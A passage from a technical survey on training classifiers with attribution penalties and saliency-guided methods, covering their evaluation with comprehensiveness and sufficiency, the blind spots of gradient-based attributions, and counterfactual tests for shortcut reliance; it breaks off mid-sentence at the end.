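None of the four research questions in *ER-Test* involved wrong rationales, but some results indicate how much a rationale's content matters. Rationales built automatically from a dictionary of sentiment words worked about as well as human rationales for individual sentences. Using gradient × input, accuracy on Movies was 95.8 percent with the dictionary and 95.5 percent with the individual rationales. The details of each human explanation therefore contributed little, though the dictionary still marks relevant words.

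Joshi and colleagues also estimated that, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, half an hour of marking rationales (enough for 16) improved the network about as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences (enough for 615). They suggest that the new labels helped slowly because they came from different annotators than the original data. But 16 examples are very few to teach a network which words express sentiment. A test with 16 wrong rationales would show whether their content mattered.

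The choice of loss can reverse the effect. On posts from Stormfront, a squared-error penalty on gradient × input for identity terms raised the false-positive gap between groups from 1.11 to 2.18, while the ranking loss lowered it to 0.56.

Kamp and colleagues tested attention guidance more broadly, with four small transformers on six datasets. Guidance could improve classification on new topics, but the gains were inconsistent across tasks and models. They also measured how informative the rationales were, by comparing the probability that an ordinary network gives the correct label for the whole text x with the probability for the rationale r alone:

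p(label | x) − p(label | r).

A value near zero means the rationale is enough for the prediction. If the gains came from the information in the rationales, more informative rationales should help more, but Kamp and colleagues did not find this pattern.

The most recent large gains come from annotations made by a language model. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes class-aware attribution priors meant to separate similar categories, such as requests to set an alarm and requests to check one. The method gives Llama 3 the full list of categories, hides random words in a message, and records the probability Llama 3 assigns to the correct category. A linear model fitted to these probabilities gives each word a score. A smaller network then learns to match its integrated gradients to a combination of these scores, LIME scores, and the integrated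 gradients of an ordinary network.

On Banking77, a set of 13,083 messages from bank customers in 77 categories, accuracy rose from 92.6 to 93.5 percent. On messages that GPT-4o had altered with keywords from a confusable category, it rose from 70.3 to 85.0 percent. The altered messages test behaviour directly, but the class-aware method selected the keywords, so the test may favour networks trained on that method's scores.

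The experiments had no control with random or shuffled scores, but one comparison partly serves that purpose. It trained a new network to match only the integrated gradients of an ordinary one. The ordinary network learned from the same labels, so its attributions contain no outside knowledge about which words should matter. Matching them raised accuracy on the altered messages to 77.9 percent, about half of the full gain. With five training examples per category, it also gave the highest accuracy on ordinary Banking77 messages, 79.1 percent, compared with 78.6 for the full combination and 74.0 without guidance. Shuffling the scores among the words of each message would show whether the rest of the gain depends on choosing the right words.

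## Training for clearer saliency without annotations

Training a network to match an ordinary network's attributions, as in the Banking77 comparison, needs no annotations. Other methods without annotations train a network to concentrate its attributions on a few features, without specifying which ones. Researchers often draw these attributions over an image as a saliency map.

### Saliency guided training

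Maps of input gradients are often noisy, with high values scattered over the background. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, reasoned that irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero. For each training example X, their method does the following:

1. Compute the input gradients and rank the features by them.
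2. Replace the k lowest-ranked features with random values from the range of the data, which gives a masked copy X̃.
3. Run the network on X and X̃, and penalize the difference between the two outputs.

The loss for one example is

L(f(X), y) + λ · KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c).

L is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities p and q differ and is zero when they are identical. Ismail and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. They masked half the pixels of each image and 60 to 80 percent of the words in each text, replacing each masked word with the nearest high-ranked word before it.

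Suppose a network computes the probability of pneumonia by applying the logistic function to the score

2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃ + 0.8x₄ + 0.5x₅ − 3.

If all five features equal 1, the score is 2.8 and the probability is 0.943. The last two features have the smallest gradients. If the random draws replace them with 0 and 0.2, the score falls to 1.6, the probability falls to 0.832, and the divergence is 0.056. A gradient step of size 1 on the divergence lowers the weights of the two masked features from 0.8 to 0.74 and from 0.5 to 0.46. It raises each of the other three weights by about 0.05. The penalty therefore shifts reliance toward the features that already rank high.

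The masked copy depends on the network's weights, because the weights determine the ranking. But a tiny change in the weights doesn't change the ranking unless two features are almost tied, so the derivative of the ranking is zero nearly everywhere. Training can therefore treat the choice of features as fixed and avoid double backpropagation. It still needs an extra backward pass to rank the features and extra passes for the masked copy. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and memory use doubled.

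(As printed, the formula sorts gradients by signed value, so it would mask features with strongly negative gradients first. Ranking by absolute size avoids this, and it fits the researchers' own description of gradients near zero as uninformative.)

The maps became visibly cleaner, and accuracy hardly changed. It went from 99.4 to 99.3 percent on MNIST, from 92.0 to 91.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 96.6 to 96.9 on photographs of 260 bird species.

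### Scoring a ranking by masking

A cleaner map isn't necessarily a more faithful one, so researchers test whether the top-ranked features really influence the output. Let R be the top-ranked words of a text X, and f the probability of the predicted class. Two common scores are

comprehensiveness = f(X) − f(X without R),
sufficiency = f(X) − f(R alone).

Sufficiency works like the measure Kamp and colleagues used for human rationales, so lower values are better. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because deleting the words that matter should lower the probability a lot. Ismail and colleagues averaged both scores over several sizes of R, from 1 to 50 percent of the words. The table gives their results for input gradients on film reviews, FEVER (claims to check against a text) and e-SNLI (pairs of sentences).

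| | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary (%) | 88.9 | 72.3 | 90.3 |
| Accuracy, guided (%) | 89.8 | 72.6 | 90.7 |
| Comprehensiveness, ordinary | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.117 |
| Comprehensiveness, guided | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.126 |
| Comprehensiveness, random ranking | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Sufficiency, ordinary | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.420 |
| Sufficiency, guided | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.387 |
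| Sufficiency, random ranking | 0.294 | 0.003 | 0.366 |

Both scores improved clearly only on the film reviews. On FEVER and e-SNLI, words picked at random had better sufficiency than the words with the largest gradients, with or without guided training, so sufficiency is weak evidence about the quality of the rankings on those two datasets.

For images, the usual test is to delete the top-ranked pixels step by step and plot the accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell much faster for the guided network, and the area under its curve was 1,818, compared with 3,360 for the ordinary network. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses a similar test to evaluate maps for a vision-language model. It deletes the most salient pixels, or adds them to a blank canvas, and measures the probability of the model's original response.

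### Does a better score mean a better ranking?

Guided training teaches a network to keep its prediction when only the top-ranked features are intact, which is almost exactly what sufficiency measures. Suppose an ordinary network assigns a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, but only 0.60 when given just the two top-ranked words, partly because it was never trained on such fragments. Its sufficiency is the difference, 0.30. If training on fragments raises the 0.60 to 0.88, sufficiency improves to 0.02 even though the ranking is the same.

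This can't explain the deletion result on MNIST, since tolerance of missing pixels would slow the fall in accuracy. But accuracy could fall faster because the network has become more fragile or uses fewer pixels, even if its saliency map is no more accurate. *Reproducibility study of “LICO”* (2024) re-tested another training method, which uses text prompts to make saliency maps clearer. It did not confirm the claimed gains in interpretability and accuracy, and found that the original evaluation favoured non-robust models.

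Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how far such scores can differ between comparable models. They took existing BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and masked the top-ranked words one at a time until the answer changed. The fewer words this takes, the higher the score. On Wikipedia's toxic comments, the two models had almost the same F1 (90.3 and 90.7), but BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86 percent of the comments. Since most of the comments were harmless, and deleting words rarely makes a harmless comment toxic, RoBERTa's behaviour was arguably better. The paper concludes that these scores can be used to compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. This limit also applies to comparing a guided network with an ordinary one, since they are different models.

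A partial remedy is to score a random ranking on each network and count only the improvement over it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) treats an explanation as faithful only if masking its top words hurts performance more than masking random ones. Ismail and colleagues give a single random baseline for each text dataset, so their table can't show whether a network scores better because it tolerates masking differently or because its ranking is better. The choice of score also matters, since *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) reports that existing scores for vision transformers fail to identify random attributions as uninformative.

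However, a network may need to tolerate masking for its saliency map to be accurate. If it has never seen a masked image, its output may change because the grey patch looks strange, even when the hidden pixels were irrelevant. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) defines the correct attribution as the smallest set of features that carries all the information about the label. It proves, for an ideal classifier and data without redundant signals, that masking can recover this set only if the network is robust to erasing everything else. Testing a map's accuracy still requires a standard other than masking.

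### Tests with known relevant features

Synthetic data provides such a standard. Ismail and colleagues used ten datasets of time series with 50 features at 50 time steps, in which only certain entries differ between the classes. Precision measures how much of the top of the ranking is made up of these informative entries. For each kind of training separately, they subtracted the precision of a random ranking from the measured precision, and averaged over the datasets.

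| Network | Input gradient, ordinary | Input gradient, guided | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| LSTM with attention to inputs | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

(An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time.)

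For the convolutional network and the LSTM with attention, precision rose with all six attribution methods tested, which is the best evidence that guided training can improve a ranking. For the transformer, precision fell with five of the six methods, and recall, which measures how many of the informative entries the ranking finds, fell with four. The paper's appendix, however, states that recall improved. All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate, so these differences could not be seen from accuracy. A map can have low recall without being wrong, because a network may need only some of the informative entries.

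One reason guided training fails may be that its initial ranking of pixels by gradient is unreliable. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used images with a digit in one block and nothing informative in the other, and found that the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the uninformative block. Guided training would leave those pixels unmasked.

Retraining is another way to keep a network's tolerance of masking from affecting the score. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new network on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. The weakness of this method is that the new network can often use redundant features instead. On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues compared retraining with painting the deleted pixels black, the images' natural background color, and the two methods gave different accuracy curves. They did not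 use retraining to compare guided networks with ordinary ones.

### Learning the mask

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, replace the gradient ranking with a second network, the masker. Their method, ALIGN, trains the masker and the classifier in turns. The masker produces a mask M with values between 0 and 1, and its loss is

One objective for a saliency mask M is to minimize (d − 1)² + λ₁ · (size of M) + λ₂ · (roughness of M), with d = f(x · M) − f(x · (1 − M)). Here d is the model's output on the part of the input that the mask keeps, minus its output on the part that the mask removes. The first term pushes d toward 1, and the other two penalize large or rough masks.

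f is the probability of the correct class, so d is high when the classifier predicts that class from the part of the image inside the mask but not from the rest. Training then combines a classification loss on the labels with a loss that matches the classifier's GradCAM map to M and a term that keeps its maps consistent when two images of the same class are blended.

Hong and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on four collections of everyday photographs and on wildlife photographs from four locations. ALIGN had the highest accuracy on six of the eight datasets and averaged 84.2 percent, compared with 82.8 for ordinary training. When they trained on one photograph collection and tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate in 8 of 12 pairings and averaged 65.9 percent, compared with 64.6. Its explanation scores were more mixed, with the best sufficiency on three datasets and the best comprehensiveness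 on four.

The same experiments independently tested saliency guided training. Compared with ordinary training, it improved sufficiency on only three of the eight datasets and comprehensiveness on three, and it lowered average accuracy slightly, to 81.9 percent. The scores may put guided training at a disadvantage because they used GradCAM maps, while guided training ranks pixels by input gradients.

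ALIGN also passed a version of the wrong-annotation control. Hong and colleagues replaced the learned mask with the brightness of each pixel, which has no particular connection to the label. Average accuracy was 82.4 percent, slightly below the 82.8 percent without any mask, so the content of the learned masks seems to matter. Masks from a general segmentation program gave 82.1 percent.

### Hiding the least important squares

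X-SHIELD is closer to saliency guided training. Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, divide each image into 64 squares, fill the squares with the smallest gradients with the image's average colour, and penalize the divergence between the two outputs in both directions:

KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) + KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)).

They usually hid far less than half the image, between 3 and 27 percent in their best settings. TranSpread's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), a press notice for the journal version, reports higher accuracy in 13 of 14 configurations, with about 31 percent more training time. On photographs of flowers, accuracy rose from 90.8 to 92.5 percent with the smaller of the two networks. But except on ImageNet, these figures compare the best result from several hiding rates with a single result for ordinary training.

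Sevillano and colleagues also tried hiding squares at random. On the six datasets other than ImageNet, hiding the least important squares raised accuracy by an average of 0.92 points, and hiding random squares raised it by 0.81. Using an explanation to choose the squares therefore added only 0.11 points on average.

Choosing what to hide by importance made LIME explanations of the same image vary less when recomputed and concentrate on fewer squares. According to the press notice, the explanations also became more "prescriptive", meaning better at predicting which change to an image would alter the answer. But in the 2024 paper's statistical test, random hiding did better on that measure. The paper compares explanations only across the two kinds of hiding, so it doesn't show an improvement over ordinary training.

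### Penalizing the entropy of SHAP values

For tables of data, Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, adds two penalties to LightGBM, a program that builds a prediction from many small decision trees. They act on SHAP values, which are attributions of the Shapley-Shubik type. The first penalty is the entropy of the attributions,

−(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is feature j's share of the total attribution for example i. It is zero when one feature has all the attribution. The second is the average difference between the attributions of two examples. Saadallah describes it as a penalty on differences between similar examples, but the formula includes every pair, so it also discourages a model from using different evidence for very different patients.

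On five classification datasets, average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65 and F1 rose from 0.914 to 0.921. On five regression datasets, entropy fell from 1.17 to 1.12 and the typical error from 11.78 to 11.45. Stability, which the second penalty was meant to improve, got slightly worse in both groups. The paper doesn't derive how the SHAP terms influence the choice of each new tree and includes no control with shuffled attributions, so the source of the small accuracy gains is uncertain.

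### Concentrating on a shortcut

Like a smoothness penalty, these penalties don't distinguish a lung from a hospital tag. In the toy X-ray with attributions of 1 for the lung and 2 for the tag, the entropy is 0.64. It would be 0 if either the lung or the tag had all the attribution. The tag already has the larger share, so small steps that lower the entropy move more attribution to it. Saliency guided training has the same tendency. If x₁ in the five-feature example were the tag, the training step would raise its weight.

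ALIGN's masker could also reinforce a shortcut. Suppose a classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95 from the tag alone and 0.05 from everything else. Excluding the other loss terms, a mask around the tag has d = 0.9 and a loss of 0.01, while a mask around everything else has d = −0.9 and a loss of 3.61. The masker would therefore mark the tag, and the classifier would then learn to match that mask.

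Sparsity isn't always desirable either. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) offers one penalty that concentrates attributions and another that keeps any single feature from becoming too important, which is useful when, for example, an attacker could tamper with any one sensor.

Bhalla and colleagues trained a network that relied entirely on a shortcut, then retrained it to produce clearer saliency maps. They added a barely visible patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0. They then alternated between finding, for each image, the smallest mask that preserved the network's output and training the network to ignore everything outside that mask. The resulting masks had an overlap score of 0.82 with the patches, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the best standard attribution method and 0.02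 for input gradients. The retrained network agreed with the original on every image, so its diagnoses were still useless outside that dataset, even though its maps were sparse and accurate.

Such a map does make the shortcut easier to find. In photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, the same method showed that the network used glasses as a sign of dark hair, a pairing the researchers had deliberately put in the data. It also showed that the network used wrinkles and bow ties as signs of grey hair, which the researchers had not known. A person can then decide which features to rule out and supply the masks for an ordinary attribution penalty.

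Adversarial training can also produce sparse maps, without any penalty on attributions. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the output of a linear model with weights w can change by up to ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|, so the training acts like an L1 penalty on the weights. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They show that, as the data and the network grow and the pixel changes shrink, a method closely related to adversarial training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that balances a small L1 norm of the input gradients against low complexity.

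Training for clearer saliency can greatly reduce accuracy. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient of gradient maps on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.68 but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9 to 80.5 percent. The maps also became less stable between images with nearly the same output. Smoothing the network's internal features recovered some of that stability, and 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more trustworthy, but accuracy remained about 10 points below that of the ordinary network.

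## Why a zero attribution does not show that a feature is ignored

The explanation loss stops penalizing an unwanted feature once the feature's attribution reaches zero. The model may then ignore the feature, or it may depend on it in a way the attribution method misses. This mismatch between attribution and dependence occurred in the review classifiers, and a few small functions show how it arises.

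### Blind spots of gradients and integrated gradients

In the earlier toy X-ray example, x₁ is lung cloudiness and x₂ is tag brightness. Suppose every tag in the training data is either absent (x₂ = 0) or fully bright (x₂ = 1). The function s(t) = 3t² − 2t³ rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, and its slope, 6t(1 − t), is zero at both ends.

If the pneumonia score is x₁ + 2s(x₂), its slope with respect to the tag is zero on every training X-ray, so a penalty on that slope is also zero. Yet blacking out the tag lowers the score of the X-ray (1, 1) from 3 to 1. The function s changes only at intermediate brightness, where there is no training data. A ReLU network can do the same with two units, because ReLU(5x₂ − 2) − ReLU(5x₂ − 3) is 0 up to a brightness of 0.4 and 1 from 0.6 onwards. Its slope is zero near both training values, so penalizing the slope on slightly noisy copies of the images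 wouldn't help either.

Integrated gradients take in the slopes between 0 and 1, so they give the tag its full 2 points. But they can miss a dependence that changes sign along the path. Suppose the score is x₂(2x₁ − 1), so that the tag raises the score of a cloudy lung and lowers that of a clear one. On the line from a black baseline to (1, 1), both features equal α, and the slope for the tag is 2α − 1. This slope runs from −1 to 1 and averages zero, so the tag gets an attribution of 0 and the lung gets the whole score of 1, even though blacking out the tag would lower the score to 0.

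| Score | Input gradient for the tag at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients for the tag | Drop when the tag is blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2s(x₂) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂(2x₁ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s(x₂)(2x₁ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither method detects that the function in the last row uses the tag. Suppose every sick patient in the training data has a cloudy lung and a tag, (1, 1), and every healthy patient has neither, (0, 0). The function gives them the correct scores of 1 and 0, and the tag's attribution is zero on every training X-ray. The tag's expected gradients are also zero when these X-rays are the baselines. But a sick patient without a tag, (1, 0), gets a score of 0, the same as a healthy patient. Training with single random draws would still penalize this function, because the squares of the individual draws can't cancel.

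Like a black pixel, any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. Suppose a missing tag raises a model's pneumonia score, which is 2(1 − x₂). Against a black image, the tag feature in an untagged X-ray has an attribution of 0, even though adding a bright tag would lower the score from 2 to 0. Expected gradients do better here, giving an attribution of 1 if half the baselines have a bright tag.

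Attributions can also cancel when they are summed over a word's embedding, as Liu and Avci do. Suppose the model's score is 3e₁ − 3e₂ for a word with embedding (e₁, e₂), and the baseline is (0, 0). If the word's embedding is (1, 1), the attributions to e₁ and e₂ are 3 and −3, so the word's total is 0. Yet replacing it with a word whose embedding is (1, 0) raises the score from 0 to 3. Squaring the two attributions before adding them would give a penalty of 18 instead of 0. Liu and Avci's list of identity terms gives some protection, because the second word would have a penalty of 9 if it were also on the list.

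### A penalty that vanishes at even odds

The original penalty by Ross and colleagues has another blind spot, which comes from summing the log probabilities. With two classes, let z be the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. Adding them and applying the chain rule gives

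∂/∂xᵢ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ.

At p = 0.5 this is zero, no matter how strongly the logit depends on the feature. If z = 4x₂ − 2, the penalty is zero when the tag's brightness is 0.5, even though changing the brightness from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

The penalty contains the square of this factor, which is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0.96 at p = 0.99. It is therefore weakest near the decision boundary, where a small change in the tag can most easily change the answer. A penalty on the gradient of p itself is instead weakest when the model is confident, because its factor, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Penalizing the gradient of the logit would avoid both factors.

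With K classes, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to the raw score of class k is 1 − Kpₖ. All of these derivatives are zero when the network gives every class the same probability. An untrained network therefore starts with almost no penalty, and a trained one can lower its penalty by becoming less confident. This may partly explain why Ross and colleagues' network fell to random guessing at very high penalty strengths.

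### The same attribution for very different models

Better formulas can remove some of these blind spots, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a class of methods including integrated gradients and SHAP must have them. The methods in this class are complete. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Under mild conditions, for any attribution value and any model behaviour near an input, such as rising steeply with a feature or not changing at all, there is a piecewise linear model that has both.

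If a model has a single feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. When the baselines are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the model f(x) = kx has an average output of 0, so the attribution at x = 0 is 0 for every slope k. In general, changing a model's outputs far from the input can produce any attribution, even if its outputs near the input stay the same.

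The theorem concerns the worst case over all models, and training might rarely produce worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict which features affected the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Input gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the image datasets. The image experiments tested single pixels, which is harder than testing a whole patch. None of the networks was trained with an attribution penalty.

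Comparing attribution maps with each other doesn't solve the problem. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) points out that a model's maps for an image and a geometrically transformed copy can agree while its predictions remain sensitive to the transformation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* notes that people can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

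### When zero does mean no dependence

A zero slope does show that a feature is ignored if it holds over a whole range of the feature and not just at one value. Hold the lung at x₁ and let the tag's brightness go from a to b. For a continuous model like those above,

f(x₁, b) − f(x₁, a) = ∫ₐᵇ ∂f(x₁, t)/∂x₂ dt.

If the slope is zero throughout a range with no gaps, the two scores are equal. If there is a gap, they can differ. For example, the two-unit ReLU function is flat from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, but has a different value on each stretch.

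The conclusion also holds only for the lung value at which it was tested. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ · max(0, x₁ − 1). The tag has no effect on any patient whose cloudiness is 1 or less, but it adds a point to the score of a patient with a cloudiness of 2. If the training data contains only patients with a cloudiness of 1 or less, checking every tag brightness on every training image will not reveal this effect.

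Slopes are rarely exactly zero, so a bound is more useful. If the slope never exceeds δ in size, changing the tag by ε can change the score by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound for any set of masked features, δε(1 + ε/2), where δ limits the gradient throughout the region and ε is the size of the change. Their proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative, but it does not always do so. For example, sin(100x)/100 has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative of up to 100. Their bound still holds, because adding up the slopes along a straight line gives the tighter bound δε. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the limit is 0.1 instead of 0.15. Penalties that limit the gradient over a whole region are one remedy for this problem.

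### Zero at the data points requires a smooth model

A penalty at the training points alone can still work if the slope can't change quickly between them. Suppose the slope of the model's output with respect to the tag's brightness is zero at brightness 0 and 1, and the second derivative never exceeds M in magnitude. The slope can grow at rate M for at most half the distance before it has to shrink back to zero, so the total effect is at most M/4. An effect of 2 points therefore requires an M of at least 8.

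Heo and colleagues prove a related theorem in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They consider functions of two features, of which the second is the shortcut. The functions come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in which the outputs at two points x and x̃ have the covariance

k(x, x̃) = exp(−(x₁ − x̃₁)²/2θ₁² − (x₂ − x̃₂)²/2θ₂²).

The length scales θ₁ and θ₂ set how far each feature must move before the function changes much. 1/θ₁² and 1/θ₂² follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, so each has mean α/β. A small α/β means long length scales and smooth functions.

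Heo and colleagues then fit the function to the labels and also require ∂f/∂x₂ = 0 at every training point, as if a gradient penalty had worked perfectly. Their result is that increasing the shortcut by δ still changes the output:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ leaves out constant factors. The remaining dependence is proportional to α/β, so it becomes small only if the functions become very smooth. The same α and β apply to both features, which means smoothing out the tag also smooths out the lung. A separate setting for each feature would avoid this, but Heo and colleagues argue that deep networks have only general controls such as weight decay.

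The proof uses approximations, including the assumption that x₂ is much further than δ from every training point, so the formula is more useful for describing how the dependence scales than as an exact bound. For a two-layer ReLU network whose masked gradients are zero at the training points, Heo and colleagues derive a limit on the change in output that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

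A small network that separates two classes of points in a plane illustrates the problem. The horizontal coordinate is the intended feature and the vertical one is the shortcut, so a network that ignores the shortcut should have a vertical boundary. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary is nearly vertical close to every training point but curves in between. Strong weight decay straightens it. Training against worst-case changes in the shortcut gives a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay.

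Too much smoothing can also lower accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues found that models trained with the gradient penalty quickly became less accurate as weight decay rose above its best value.

### Information that returns through another feature

Sometimes a zero attribution is correct and the model still uses the shortcut's information. Suppose the tag identifies the hospital, and so does the contrast of the scanner, x₃, which equals x₂ on every training image. A linear model computes

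f = x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

Only the sum w₂ + w₃ affects the training predictions. If the best sum is 2, weight decay splits it evenly, with w₂ = w₃ = 1. A strong penalty on the tag changes the weights to w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 2. The tag now has no effect, so all of the methods above correctly give it zero attribution. But every training prediction stays the same, and the model relies on the hospital as much as before.

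The second feature doesn't have to be a perfect copy. Suppose x₂ has variance 1, x₃ is x₂ plus independent noise with variance 0.25, and neither is related to the lung. The best replacement for 2x₂ is then 1.6x₃, which recovers 80 percent of its variance.

Fel and colleagues predicted a similar effect inside networks and then observed it. On Waterbirds, they penalized the direction in a network's activations that separated land from water backgrounds. During training, the difference between the two backgrounds developed a component at right angles to that direction, which a penalty fixed to the original direction would miss. Worst-group accuracy still rose, even when they kept the direction fixed.

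When the data contain several shortcuts, suppressing one can also make a model rely more on the others. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but attribute it mainly to incomplete masks. That explanation is reasonable for a second tag in another corner of the image, which a mask could also cover, but less convincing for scanner contrast, which a mask can't separate from the lung.

### Not using a feature and not representing it

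The probes on Waterbirds showed that a network can represent a feature while relying on it much less. Removing a feature from the representation is enough to stop the network from using it, but it isn't necessary.

Fel and colleagues also trained networks with LEACE, which removes any information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the activations. Because the final layer no longer received this information, the earlier layers did not have to delete it. Before the removal step, the difference between the average activations for land and water kept 86 percent of its size in one network and 90 percent in another.

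In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retrained only the last layer of a BERT classifier for toxic comments, using data balanced across combinations of label and text pattern, such as a mention of religion. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, even though the earlier layers were frozen and so represented the same information as before.

### Testing reliance without attributions

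*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that training with an attribution penalty doesn't replace testing the model afterwards. The most direct test is to change the feature and run the model again, as with the randomized swatches.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a test needs. The test tries random values of the feature and reports a dependence if the output ever changes. Suppose the feature can vary over a range of 0.05, the slope never exceeds 1, and the test should detect any effect of at least 0.01. Their formula gives each random value at least a 40 percent chance of revealing the effect, so five runs have at least a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten features that may act only in combination, they estimate about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test every possible background of an image this way.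 Researchers have to choose changes that resemble what the model will encounter in use.

For text, matched counterfactuals serve this purpose. These are pairs of texts that differ in the suspected shortcut but have the same correct label, like the templates with swapped identity terms. Ravuru and Srivastava generated such pairs automatically for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI, in which the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Their procedure has four main steps:

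1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences are related. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the relation.
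4. The researchers compare the classifier's probability for the linked label before and after the edit.

The table shows four of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Drop on BERT (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
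| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Both networks had the same training data, so correlations in the data alone couldn't have revealed this difference. The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern, though the conclusion is true in general. The average drop on BERT was larger for this pattern than for the one above it, and this pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples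 to confirm an effect.

The test's result also depends on what the edits keep fixed. On film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could check, all of them lists of sentiment words. The edits have to preserve the sentiment, so they may replace "superb" with another word of praise. If the prediction stays the same, the network doesn't need that particular word, but it may still rely on words of praise. Edits can also change other properties of a text by accident. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. And because the procedure uses a single edit to remove patterns that occur together, the measured drop can overstate the effect of each one.

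Testing a model on a held-out distribution shift doesn't require editing inputs. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs built so that relying on shared words often gives the wrong answer. The ordinary BERT classifier got about 52 percent of them right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ravuru and Srivastava then trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the confirmed patterns, so that BERT would gain less from learning them, and accuracy rose to 65 percent. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.5 to 78.6 percent. This kind of test measures how the whole model performs on new text, but it can't show which pattern caused the errors. None of these classifiers had an attribution penalty. Running the same edits on a classifier with and without one would show whether the penalty reduces reliance on shared words.

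## Penalizing the response to perturbations instead

If a feature shouldn't matter, researchers can train a network to answer correctly when that feature changes, without computing an attribution. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo and colleagues do this with the same masks that gradient penalties use. They minimize

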